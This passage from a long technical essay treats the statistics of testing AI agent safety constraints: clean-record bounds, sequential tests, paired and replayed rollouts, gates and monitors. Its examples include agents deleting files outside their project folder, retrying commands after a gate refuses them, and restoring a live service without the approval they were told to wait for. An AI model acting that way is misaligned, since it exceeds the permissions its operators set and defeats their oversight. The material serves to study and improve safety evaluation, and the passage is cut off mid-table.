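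Kaur also calculates in the preprint that, at a harm rate of 1% and 520 trials, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. This is correct but easy to misread, because the comparison is with a rate of 0.5% and both results favour that lower rate. The two rates predict about five harms and about three, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur mentions later in the paper. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harm favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean record. If the alternative is a rate of exactly zero, one confirmed deletion rules it out.

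### Ninety empty cells

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) studied how language models explain a tool failure as such failures become rarer. Three small open-weight models called a tool repeatedly, and the software made each call fail at random with a set probability. The eight probabilities ranged from 0.2 down to 0.0001. Combined with the models and the other conditions, they made 240 cells, with 50 trials in each cell at the six lower probabilities.

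At the three lowest failure rates (0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001), none of the 90 cells contained a failure. By the formula, a cell of 50 trials has a 95.1%, 97.5% or 99.5% chance of containing no failures at these respective rates, so about 88 of the 90 should be empty. An early analysis, written before Mao filled these cells with real failures, appeared to show the models' explanations collapsing at the lowest rates, as the study had predicted. Once the cells were filled, the explanations stayed at about 17 to 19 words.

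The match between 88 expected and 90 observed empty cells is weaker confirmation than it seems. If the cells were independent, all 90 would be empty only about 9% of the time. But Mao used one random seed for all the cells at a given probability. If the cells at each probability therefore shared the same schedule of failures, the experiment had only three schedules, and the chance that all three were empty is 92%.

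At the lowest setting, a 95% chance of seeing a failure would have required almost 30,000 trials per cell, which was impractical on a laptop. Mao instead guaranteed one failure in every cell, at a position chosen in advance. To make the failure look rare, the software described a long run of earlier successes to the model and placed a block of written-out successes just before the failure. The model generated the responses to the failure and to the trials around it, and templates filled in most of the others.

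The repair shows how a model reacts after a failure without having to wait for one to happen. It can't show how often failures happen, since the experimenter fixed that. It also makes an effect of rarity hard to separate from an effect of the script, because the rare failures all come from partly scripted sessions and the common ones all come from fully live sessions. Mao tested for a difference between the two kinds of session and found none, but acknowledges that this overlap leaves the test with little power.

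### Repeated runs of the same task

Independence also fails in less obvious ways in agent tests. Writing thousands of realistic tasks takes a lot of work, so testers write a few and run each many times. If some tasks are more likely than others to lead to a violation, repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome, and the rollouts provide less information than the same number of independent rollouts would.

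The standard correction, the design effect, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of rollouts per task and ρ is the correlation between two rollouts of the same task. Dividing the total number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 600 tasks, ten rollouts of each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and 6,000 rollouts are worth about 3,160 independent ones.

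This formula describes how correlation inflates the variance of an average. As Kaur points out, putting the effective sample size into (1 − p)^n is only a rough shortcut. The beta-binomial model is better suited to the job. It gives each task its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that m rollouts of one task all pass without a violation is then

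b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

and raising this to the power of the number of tasks gives the chance of a completely clean record. For the 600 tasks above, the model gives an 88% chance of at least one deletion, while the shortcut gives 79%.

The problem can be much worse for the invented agent. Suppose each task comes with a fixed disk image, and the disk is full in one task out of 1,000. The agent deletes the cache in half of its rollouts on full-disk tasks and never on other tasks, which makes ρ about 0.5. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one deletion in 6,000 rollouts for different ways of dividing them among tasks.

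| Tasks × rollouts of each | Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | Disk state fixed by the task |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 × 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 600 × 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 60 × 100 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 × 6,000 | 3% | 0.1% |

When the environment rarely offers the forbidden action, a tester should run as many different tasks as possible, once each. Repeating tasks is more useful when every task offers the action but the agent seldom takes it.

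*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) is an example of the second kind of test. It sampled 90 prompts 100 times each, for 9,000 responses per model, and treated each response as an independent trial, while noting that this may make the estimates look too precise. Even a correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same prompt would make the 9,000 responses equivalent to about 830 independent ones. For its comparison across temperature settings, the study accounted for this correlation by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses to calculate error bars. But that method fails when a test finds no failures, because every resample also contains none and the error bar shrinks to zero.

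A tester also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no events to correlate, but can avoid guessing it by counting each task as one trial. Six hundred tasks without a deletion give an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate per rollout, however strongly the repeats are correlated. Treating all 6,000 rollouts as independent would have given 0.05%.

The choice of unit also matters in reports. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts led to at least one response worse than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than a standard refusal.

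Rollouts can also affect one another directly, as some did in the AISI cybersecurity evaluation. If the hypothetical agent deletes the cache in one rollout and the next rollout starts on the same machine, it will have no cache to delete, so the tester should restore the machine before each rollout. Kaur would count a hundred attacks by a human expert as one trial if the expert adjusted each attack to the agent's last reply.

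### Deciding when to stop

The bounds above assume that the tester fixes the number of rollouts before starting. Suppose a developer wants to show that the deletion rate is below 0.0005 and plans 5,990 rollouts, but one deletion occurs. The developer then extends the test, because one deletion in about 9,490 rollouts would also bring the ordinary 95% bound to 0.0005, as would two in 12,590 or three in 15,510. If the true rate is exactly 0.0005, the original plan would wrongly pass the agent 5% of the time. Allowing these three extensions raises this to about 11%, and with no limit on extensions the agent would eventually pass for certain. Each bound is correct for a test of that fixed length, but extending the test gives the developer several chances to pass the agent.

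A record with no events is an exception. To claim a rate below 0.0005 from such a record, the tester needs 5,990 rollouts without a deletion. An agent with a rate of 0.0005 gets that far only 5% of the time, however often the tester looks at the results along the way. A simulation on the blog Decision Science News is consistent with this. It stopped each series of trials halfway to the first defect, and almost all of the rule-of-three bounds were above the true rate.

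The exception no longer holds if the tester restarts the count after a deletion, as a developer might after adjusting the prompt in response. Even if the adjustments have no effect, the developer will eventually get a clean run of 5,990 rollouts, after an average of 38,000 rollouts in total. Reporting only that last run would leave out about 19 deletions.

A tester who stops at the first deletion and divides one by the number of rollouts will overestimate the invented agent's deletion rate by a factor of 7.6 on average, because early deletions produce very large estimates. Broadwater suggests that testers stop sampling once the estimate settles. This took about 20 to 50 samples per prompt in that study, but failures were common there, at several percent of responses. With the invented agent, the estimate would stay at zero for about the first 2,000 rollouts, so it would appear settled while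 still being wrong.

A sequential test sets its stopping rule in advance, so the tester can check the results after every rollout without raising the error rate. If the only question is whether the agent ever deletes files without its safety rule, the tester can stop at the first deletion or after 5,990 clean rollouts. If the true deletion rate is 0.0005 per rollout, this takes about 1,900 rollouts on average and misses the problem 5% of the time, the same as the fixed plan.

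The classic method for distinguishing two nonzero rates is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It updates the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower after each rollout and stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits, such as 20 and 1/20. If the rates are 0.0005 and 0.00005, each deletion multiplies the ratio by ten, and each clean rollout lowers it by about 0.045%. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 when the lower rate is true is at most one in 20, as is the chance that it ever falls to 1/20 when the higher rate is true.

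After two deletions within the first 3,500 rollouts, the tester could stop and accept the higher rate. With no deletions, the tester would accept the lower rate after 6,656 rollouts, and a single deletion along the way would raise that to about 11,770. Sequential testing therefore saves the most rollouts when the agent misbehaves.

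## Comparing rollouts with and without the constraint

To show that the rule prevents deletions, a tester has to compare rollouts with and without it, because an agent that deletes files without the rule might also delete them with it. For the invented agent, the simplest comparison takes almost 27,000 full rollouts, while the most efficient one takes about two dozen short reruns if suitable logs already exist.

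### Two independent arms

In the simplest design, the tester randomly assigns tasks to two groups of rollouts and removes the rule in one group. If the rule made no difference, each deletion would be equally likely to occur in either group, so the chance that all k deletions occur in the group without the rule would be (1/2)^k. This is 1/16, or 6.3%, for four deletions and 1/32, or 3.1%, for five. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of concluding that a useless rule works (the one-sided 5% level) therefore needs at least five deletions, even if all of them occur in the group without the rule.

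The number of deletions in n rollouts without the rule approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 0.0005n. For an 80% chance of at least five, λ must satisfy

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24) = 0.8

The solution is λ = 6.72, so an 80% chance takes n = 6.72/0.0005, or about 13,400 rollouts per arm. A 95% chance would take 18,300. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives 80% as a common target in A/B testing.

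This calculation assumes that the rule prevents every deletion. If a fifth of the deletions still happened with the rule in place, the tester would expect a few in both arms and would need about 25,000 rollouts per arm for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Kohavi and Longbotham recommend arms of equal size, which give the most statistical power for a given total number of rollouts. But a developer who has deployed the agent with its rule may already have a large arm in the logs. Suppose the logs contain 61,200 rollouts with the rule and no deletions, and the developer runs 3,220 new rollouts without the rule. If the rule made no difference, a single deletion would have only a 5% chance of falling among the new rollouts rather than the logged ones. One deletion in the new rollouts is therefore enough to show an effect at the 5% level, and there is an 80% chance of seeing at least one.

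The old logs are a fair comparison only if the tasks, the model and the method of detecting deletions were the same. Kohavi and Longbotham advise running both arms at the same time because so many outside factors change over time. If a script checks the disk before and after each test rollout but no similar script ran on users' machines, the logs would miss deletions that the test catches.

### Paired runs

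Instead of using different tasks in the two arms, the tester can run each task twice, from the same state of the machine and with the same random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices). One run of each pair has the rule and the other doesn't. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Deletion with the rule | No deletion with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion without the rule** | a pairs | b pairs |
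| **No deletion without the rule** | c pairs | d pairs |

Here a to d are counts of pairs, not rates as earlier. With n pairs, the deletion rate is (a + b)/n without the rule and (a + c)/n with it. The difference is (b − c)/n, so the pairs with the same outcome in both runs cancel out. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the pairs that differ. If the rule makes no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to count towards b or c. For large counts, the tester compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For small counts, the tester calculates the probability exactly, again treating each differing pair as a coin toss.

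For the invented agent, 13,400 pairs would contain on average 6.7 pairs with a deletion only in the run without the rule, and none with a deletion only in the run with it. The tester still needs five pairs of the first kind and none of the second, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed. Pairing helps when violations also occur with the constraint. If a fifth of the deletions still happen with the rule, and in the same pairs as without it, those pairs fall into cell a and cancel out. An 80% chance of five differing pairs then takes 16,800 pairs, compared with 25,000 rollouts per arm in the unpaired design.

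*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes exact tests as overly conservative and favours a variant called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. A four-to-none split among the differing pairs then gives a p-value of 1/32 instead of 1/16, and about 11,000 pairs are enough. However, the test keeps its error rate only approximately. When exactly four pairs differ, a useless rule will produce a four-to-none split one time in 16.

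### When one differing pair is enough

McNemar's test needs several differing pairs because any one of them could be due to chance. A tester who can reproduce a rollout action for action can rule out chance by repeating it with only the constraint changed. Any difference in what the agent does must then come from the constraint, so a single differing pair proves that the constraint binds in that rollout. For the invented agent, 3,220 pairs have an 80% chance of including at least one that differs.

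In *AGENT-RISK*, a study of how well logs predict the effect of changing an agent, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how easily exact replay breaks. With the same model, seeds and serving software, they reproduced all 99 logged rollouts. Their serving software gives the same output for the same input, whatever other requests the hardware is processing, which standard serving software doesn't guarantee. When they changed the low-level routines that perform the model's calculations, only 2 of the 99 rollouts came out the same. When they changed the numerical precision, only 1 did.

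A tester can also avoid running the model at all. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the output of every marked call to a model or an outside service. A full replay returns all the recorded outputs, so it tests only the ordinary code that connects the calls. In a "cut-point replay", the tester runs selected calls live and takes the rest from the record, for example to run a new gate on the actions that the model chose last time. The replay stops with an error if the new code makes more or fewer calls than the record contains, but it doesn't detect calls that happen in a different order. An unmarked call with a random result runs live without any warning.

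Exact replay suits gates because the agent's input stays the same until the gate acts. A prompt rule changes the input from the start, so runs with and without the rule can diverge at any point, even with the same seed. They may diverge because of what the rule means, or because any change of wording would have changed a close choice. The invented agent is idealised because its rule changes only deletions.

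### Control pairs

Without exact replay, two runs of the same task can differ even if the tester changes nothing. If the rule had no effect and the agent deleted the cache in half of its full-disk rollouts, one quarter of the full-disk pairs, or one pair in 4,000 overall, would have a deletion only in the run without the rule. If the rule works, one pair in 2,000 has this difference. A pair like this is therefore only twice as likely if the rule works as if it does nothing.

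Control pairs, in which both runs have the rule, show how often runs differ by chance. With the useless rule, half of the full-disk control pairs would have a deletion in just one run, while none would with the working rule. A/B testers do this in an A/A test, where both groups of users see the same version. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running A/A tests regularly to measure natural variation and to check that the system reports a difference only about 5% of the time at a 95% confidence level.

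A tester needs control pairs to measure the binding rate directly. Binding covers any change in the agent's actions, so the tester can't compare differences in one direction with differences in the other, as McNemar's test does. Suppose a tester compares the complete lists of executed commands, and 30% of control pairs differ. With a binding rate of 0.0005, at most 30.05% of test pairs would differ. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take more than ten million pairs of each kind. Comparing only the files outside the project folder removes almost all of this noise.

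Sharing random numbers between the two runs can also reduce noise. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) showed that on benchmark datasets this can reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models reliably. The saving is probably smaller for agents, because one different choice early in a long rollout can change everything the agent reads afterwards.

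### Analysing only the triggered cases

Almost all of the 26,900 rollouts in the two-arm test never reach a trigger state, so the rule could not have affected them. A/B testers avoid this dilution with trigger analysis, which covers only the data that a feature could have affected. Deng and Hu (2015) report in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* that at Microsoft they required trigger analysis for any feature that reached less than 20% of traffic.

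In one experiment with Microsoft's search engine, only 1.27% of sessions triggered the feature. Deng and Hu combined the trigger information with a further statistical adjustment, which cut the variance of the estimated overall effect to 1.75% of its value when they analysed all the data alike. Achieving the same reduction without these methods would take about 57 times as much data.

The invented agent would gain much less precision. Web users click and search whether or not they meet the new feature, so leaving out those who don't meet it removes noise. Rollouts that don't reach a trigger state contain no deletions, so they add little noise to the comparison. The main benefit for the tester is fewer runs, because there is no need to run a second version of a rollout in which the rule could not have mattered.

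Restricting the analysis requires a record of trigger states in both arms. In an A/B test, the software can log when it shows someone the new feature. For the control group, it has to work out and record when it would have shown the feature, which is called counterfactual logging. Without that record, analysts can't tell which people in the control group would have seen the feature. Deng and colleagues address this problem in *Zero to Hero*. For the invented agent, a script could record in every rollout, with or without the rule, when free disk space runs out and an old cache exists outside the folder.

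Checking every rollout is expensive if recognising a trigger state requires a human or an AI judge. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* proposes checking a sample and shows that the resulting bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. But with a trigger rate of one in 1,000, a judge who reads 1,000 randomly chosen rollouts will find only one trigger state on average. A crude script that flags low disk space would be much more useful than random sampling, even if the judge had to discard most of what it flags.

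The formula t × d can also give the wrong result when converting the triggered effect into an overall effect. Deng and Hu give the example of a feature that saves one user 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions and another user 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The average saving per session is 50 milliseconds for the first user and 2 for the second, so the average across users is 26. Multiplying the average saving in triggered sessions (60) by the average share of triggered sessions (30%) gives only 18. This is too low because the user who benefits more also triggers the feature more often.

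The invented agent's tasks could follow the same pattern. Suppose half of them have a trigger rate of 0.0015 and a conditional effect of 0.6, and the other half have 0.0005 and 0.2. The simple average of the two conditional effects is 0.4, which gives an ablation effect of 0.0004, a fifth too low. Weighting every triggered rollout equally gives the correct conditional effect of 0.5, because tasks that trigger more often then count for more.

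Trigger analysis also assumes that the constraint doesn't affect how often trigger states occur. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) checks this before restricting the data, by comparing the average number of triggered units across the arms. This check is weak when trigger states are rare. Each arm of the two-arm test has only about 13 triggered rollouts, so if the constraint halved the trigger rate, comparing roughly 7 with 13 would reveal the change less than half the time.

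As a second check, Deng and Hu recommend comparing the two arms on the untriggered data. This comparison showed no significant difference in any of three experiments. For the agent, even one deletion in a supposedly untriggered rollout would show that the script missed a trigger state.

### Rerunning from a saved state

Of 13,400 ordinary rollouts, about 13 reach a trigger state, and these contain nearly all the information about what the constraint does. If the tester saves the machine's state and the agent's history at that point, they can later restore both, remove the constraint and let the agent continue from there without rerunning the earlier steps.

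With 12 saved trigger states, there is an 81% chance that at least five of the reruns without the constraint contain a deletion. The tester should also rerun each state with the constraint in place. These control reruns show whether restoring a state is enough to change the agent's behaviour, for example because a background process is no longer running. The table compares the designs, assuming that the constraint never fails.

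| Design | Result needed | Work for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent arms | 5 deletions against 0 | 26,900 full rollouts |
| Pairs with random differences | 5 differing pairs against 0 | 26,900 full rollouts |
| Pairs with exact replay (gates only) | 1 differing pair | 6,400 full rollouts |
| Reruns from 12 saved trigger states | 5 deletions against 0 | 24 short reruns, plus about 12,000 logged rollouts |

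Using 12 different states matters because 12 reruns of one state would show only what the agent does with one particular full disk. The results would also be correlated, like those of repeated runs of one task.

A prompt rule is harder to remove partway through a rollout. By the time the disk is full, the agent has worked under the rule for many steps and may have written in its notes that it has to ask before deleting. Those notes remain after the tester removes the rule from the prompt. The tester can instead collect the saved states from rollouts without the rule, run on disposable machines, and add the rule when resuming from those states, but then the agent reads the rule later than it would in deployment.

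### How well targeted reruns predict live results

Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on a much larger scale. Their agent did command-line tasks in a sandbox, an isolated machine where mistakes do no damage. A second AI model, the monitor, scored the risk of each command. They counted a rollout as harmful if the agent executed a command that broke a written policy.

The researchers logged 7,200 rollouts in which every command went through, saving the state of the machine before each command with a raised risk score. They used this log to predict the effect of two gates that would refuse risky commands but let the agent try again up to twice. The looser gate would have refused at least one command in 14% of the logged rollouts and the stricter one in 41%.

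If a gate would never have acted in a rollout, the log already shows the outcome with the gate in place. For the other rollouts, we can't tell from the log how the agent would have reacted to a refusal. With the stricter gate, the share of harmful rollouts could be anywhere from 10.0%, if the agent always gave up after a refusal, to 45.1%, if it always broke the policy at the next opportunity.

To narrow the range, the researchers restored the state before each rollout's first refusal and let the agent continue with the gate active. The calculation for the stricter gate was as follows:

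- In 4,271 rollouts the gate would not have acted, and 387 of these were harmful.
- In 92 rollouts it would have acted only at the last step, and 23 of these had already become harmful.
- In the remaining 2,837, the reruns led to 730 harmful outcomes.

Together, these make up 1,140 of 7,200, or 15.8%. The researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results of live runs, which used each gate on the same tasks and seeds. The table compares these results with those from other ways of reading the log.

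| Share of harmful rollouts | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Possible range from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| **Log plus targeted reruns** | **0.279** | **0.158** |
| **Live runs with the gate** | **0.288** | **0.165** |
| Log, treating the first refusal as a stop | 0.245 | 0.100 |
| Log, leaving out only the refused commands | 0.311 | 0.190 |

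Both predictions from the reruns were within the 0.015 margin the researchers had set in advance, but they still seem slightly too low. For both gates, the 90% confidence interval for the gap between predicted and live harm excludes zero. Live harm was also higher, by only about 0.001, in two further comparisons, one with a weaker agent on similar tasks and one with an airline-booking agent. The researchers checked only that the restored files matched, so the restore may have lost some other part of the state.

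Such an error matters less when the event is rare. Zhao and colleagues prove that it changes the overall rate by at most the error in the reruns times the share of rollouts that need rerunning. For the looser gate, the gap was equivalent to an error of about 6 percentage points in the rerun cases. The same error in the invented agent's reruns would change its ablation effect by 0.00006, compared with a true value of 0.0005.

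The log without a gate can also be used to calculate each gate's ablation effect, although the researchers don't present their results this way. Removing the looser gate would raise the harm rate by 0.057, and removing the stricter one would raise it by 0.179. Dividing these effects by the share of rollouts in which each gate acts gives conditional effects of about 0.40 and 0.44. So the stricter gate has about three times the ablation effect mainly because it acts about three times as often.

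### The cost of a wrong assumption about refusals

Treating the first refusal as the end of the rollout underestimated harm by 0.043 for the looser gate and 0.065 for the stricter one, because the agent tried again after a refusal and some of the later attempts did harm. The researchers had said in advance that they would approve a gate only if they were 95% confident that harm was at most 25% and 95% confident that the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks. Both the live results and the targeted reruns led them to approve the stricter gate and reject the looser one. The estimates that treated a refusal as a stop would have reversed both decisions, because they made the looser gate look safe enough and made it seem that the stricter one kept the agent from completing enough tasks.

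A developer who removes a gate has the same problem in reverse, because the log contains refusals and retries but not what would have happened if the first command had gone through. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise logging under the most permissive gate that is safe and using that log to evaluate stricter ones. With a log from a stricter gate, the tester has to do reruns or accept a wide range of possible results.

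### What the reruns saved

The reruns used 31,706 calls to the agent's model, 15% of the 204,875 used by the live runs of both gates. That comparison overstates the reruns' advantage, because the live test was larger than necessary. The researchers later calculated that 2,232 live rollouts per gate would have reached the right decision on both gates about 90% of the time. The reruns used half as many calls as this smaller test would have.

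Even that saving depends on already having the log. Making it took 102,779 calls, and if the researchers had made it only for this purpose, the log and reruns together would have taken about twice as many calls as the smaller live test. For a developer with plenty of deployment logs, the extra work would mostly be storing states. The researchers stored 16,456 states, which took up 441 gigabytes. They later calculated that 6,332 states, taking up 173 gigabytes, would have been enough to predict harm for all gates of this type.

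The log also has to record when harm happened. If a gate ends a rollout at step five, a log that only labels the rollout "harmful" can't show whether the harm came before or after that step. In one test of a gate that ended rollouts, a log that recorded harm at each step let the researchers show with 95% confidence that at most 6.4% of rollouts were harmful. Without the step-by-step record, they could show only that at most 15.9% were.

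Starting an agent on a clean machine can give a different violation rate from starting it from a saved state. In another experiment, a second agent took over a task from a first one and broke the policy in 11.5% of rollouts. The rate was just under 12% when the second agent started from a saved copy of the first agent's final state, but 17.8% when it started from a clean machine. If the invented agent's earlier steps affect how it reacts to a full disk, a tester who only fills the disk on a new machine could also measure the wrong rate.

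### When the agent knows about the constraint

All these designs become less reliable if the agent knows about the constraint and changes its behaviour before the constraint applies. Suppose the invented agent reads its rule and decides to manage disk space carefully from the start, so that it reaches a trigger state in only one rollout out of 4,000 instead of one in 1,000. Without the rule, it would still delete files in one rollout out of 2,000. But a tester who takes the trigger rate from logs made with the rule would calculate 0.00025 × 0.5 = 0.000125, a quarter of the true effect. When the constraint changes the trigger rate, the formula needs both rates:

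ablation effect = (trigger rate without × violation rate in trigger states without) − (trigger rate with × violation rate in trigger states with)

Reruns from saved states would not correct this mistake, because they measure only what happens after the agent reaches a trigger state. When the rule keeps the agent from reaching one, there is no trigger state to save. Only rollouts that run without the rule from the beginning can show this effect.

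Zhao and colleagues tested whether knowing about a gate changes an agent's behaviour. The gate ended a rollout at the first command that scored above its risk threshold. They ran 400 tasks once under each of three conditions, using the same seeds: no gate, a gate that the prompt didn't mention, and a gate that it did. The gate ended 153 of the 400 rollouts when the prompt didn't mention it and 181 when the prompt did, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.0).

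One would expect the opposite from an agent that avoids trigger states. A log made with the announced gate would have overstated by about 18% how often the unannounced gate acts. The researchers note that they can't tell whether the difference arose because the agent anticipated the gate or simply because the prompt changed. A third version of the prompt, with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

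Harm also didn't change, with 10 harmful rollouts out of 400 in each of the three versions. So the experiment shows that announcing a gate can change how often it acts, but it gives no example of an agent behaving more safely because it knows about a gate.

The experiment also shows that pairing can help when the outcome is common. The width of the interval implies that roughly 110 of the 400 pairs differed in whether the gate ended the rollout. Treating the two sets of runs as independent would have made the interval about a third wider, and it would barely have excluded zero.

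To find out whether a gate acts partly through the agent's knowledge of it, a tester can run four versions of each task, with the gate on or off and announced or not. Announcing a gate that is off shows the effect of the announcement alone. A prompt rule can't be tested this way because it works only if the agent reads it.

### Switching a constraint off and retraining without it

A developer can remove a rule, gate or permission limit at run time without changing the model. But to remove a trained-in prohibition, the developer has to train another version of the model without it, so the comparison is between two models that may also differ in other ways.

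Pairing then saves far fewer test runs. When Zhao and colleagues gave a different, stronger model the inputs and seeds from the 99 logged rollouts, it reproduced none of them. A version that differs only in its safety training would be more similar, but even the small change in numerical precision altered all but one of the 99 rollouts. The developer can still give both models the same tasks and saved states, but can't treat a single difference in their behavior as proof that the constraint acted.

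Training is also partly random, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently. The comparison should therefore include several models trained with the prohibition and several without it. A million rollouts of one model from each group would measure the difference between those two models very precisely, but could not show how much of it the prohibition caused.

Even for a gate, switching it off can give a different result from retraining without it. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent behind a gate that ends every attempt to delete files outside the project folder, and the agent gets no reward for those rollouts. It may learn never to try. Switching the gate off afterwards would then make no difference, although a model trained without the gate might delete such files regularly. So an ablation at run time shows what would happen if the developer removed the gate from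 the current agent, but not whether it is safe to train the next one without it.

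## Interpreting an ablation that shows no difference

Two hypothetical coding agents behave identically until they reach a trigger state, in this case a full disk. Without the rule about deleting files, one still leaves everything outside its project folder alone, while the other deletes the old cache every time the disk is full. Their conditional effects, d, are 0 and 1, as far apart as they can be. A tester removes the rule from one agent without knowing which, runs it 1,000 times on ordinary tasks, and sees no deletion.

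If none of the 1,000 rollouts reached a trigger state, both agents had the same chance of producing this record. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the tester should be as unsure about d as before the test. A second arm with the rule in place doesn't help, because the two agents behave identically outside trigger states. Such records are common. With a trigger rate of 0.001, 1,000 rollouts miss every trigger state 37% of the time (0.999^1,000), and 100 rollouts do so 90% of the time.

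A single trigger state in the log provides more evidence than all the other rollouts. If the disk filled up and the agent left the cache alone, the agent can't be the one that always deletes it.

Many testers don't record trigger states. They know only that 1,000 rollouts contained no deletion, which has a 37% chance with the agent that always deletes in a trigger state and a 100% chance with the harmless one. Someone who thought the two agents equally likely should now give the harmful one a 27% probability. The probability falls only because some of the rollouts may have reached a trigger state. If the tester then searches the log and finds no trigger states, it goes back to 50%.

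A clean record limits the product of t, the probability that a rollout reaches a trigger state, and d, the probability that the agent then deletes. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean rollouts give an upper bound of 0.003 on this product. An agent that reaches a trigger state in 0.3% of rollouts and always deletes there fits this bound, and so does one that is always in a trigger state and deletes 0.3% of the time. If the tester already knows that t is 0.001, the bound rules out no value of d, since the product can't be larger than t.

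### Switching the opportunity on and off

Ying and colleagues at Tencent found the same pattern in real models when they switched both the constraints and the forbidden action on and off. They ran 1,200 rollouts across six task areas, half with urgent tasks and half with ordinary ones. The table combines the two halves.

| Violations | Constraints kept | Constraints omitted |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action available | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
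| Forbidden action available | 28 of 300 (9.3%) | 165 of 300 (55%) |

A tester who saw only the top row would have found no difference between the arms. Urgency had a much smaller effect than the constraints, raising the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the constraints were missing and a forbidden action was available.

In one task from a later part of the study, two rollouts looked the same until the third step. An operator asked the agent to prepare a plan for restoring an earlier version of a failed service, but not to carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent had to report this and wait for the person responsible for the release. The tool for restoring the old version became available only after the check had failed, so the first two steps were the same with and without the constraints, and a test that ended there would have found no difference. At the third step,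 the agent whose summary still contained the prohibition asked for approval, while the agent whose summary omitted it restored the old version in the live service.

The task came from one of ten more areas in which the researchers repeated the comparison. Every task was urgent and offered a forbidden action. Violations occurred in 62% of the 250 rollouts without the constraints and in none of the 250 with them.

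These rates are weak evidence of how often deployed agents would break the same constraints. The researchers designed the simulations so that every rollout in the ten task areas offered a forbidden action, and they ran each combination of model, task area and condition only five times. Even if all five rollouts contain a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at 48%. Rates ranged from 20% to 100% across task areas and from 30% to 92% across models, so the average of 62% depends on which areas and models the researchers chose.

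The top row shows zero violations because no forbidden action was available, so the zeros are not evidence of good behaviour. More rollouts would not have changed the count. The paper still gives a 95% interval from 0% to 1.26% for each of these cells, although the design fixed the true rate at zero.

Suppose, however, that a tester had only the 300 clean rollouts without constraints and didn't know whether any of them offered a forbidden action. If the agent commits a violation in 55% of trigger states, the highest trigger rate that fits this record at 95% confidence is:

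(1 − 0.05^(1/300)) / 0.55 = 0.0099 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8%

At that trigger rate, removing the constraints would lead to a violation in about one in 100 rollouts. At the invented agent's trigger rate of 0.1%, there would be an 85% chance of seeing no violations in 300 rollouts.

### Three causes of a null result

If both arms contain violations at the same rate, the constraint probably doesn't work. A result with no violations in either arm has three possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

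| Cause | What the log shows without the constraint | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No rollout reached a trigger state | No trigger states | Stage some |
| The agent behaves well without the constraint | Trigger states, but no attempts | Count the trigger states and put a bound on d |
| Another constraint stopped the action | Trigger states, with blocked attempts if the other constraint is a gate | Remove both constraints together |

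A log may also lack trigger states because the test could not have produced or detected them. The test machines might reset their disks every hour, or the script that looks for deletions might search the wrong folder. Medical statisticians use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, quotes this definition from an international guideline. Two drugs can produce equal results because neither works or because the trial can't measure their effect.

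A positive control tests for this. The tester sets up one full disk, runs an agent known to delete files in that situation, and confirms that the script reports the deletion. Kaur similarly recommends that evaluators first try an attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and report how often it works. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attack then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds 85% of the time against the acceptable model, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate.

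If the log contains trigger states but no attempted violations, the agent may behave well without the constraint. The tester's confidence should depend on the number of trigger states, not the total number of rollouts. After 12 trigger states without an attempt, the violation rate in such states could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper bound). Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 trigger states without an attempt. The result also applies only to the model tested. Liu and Long (2026) tried to provoke harms in three simulated environments and report in *Masked Erosion* that strong models avoided them. In other environments, they found constraints that mattered a great deal.

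### Constraints that hide each other's effect

Suppose the invented agent has both its prompt rule and a gate that stops 90% of deletions outside the project folder. The deletions per million rollouts would then be:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
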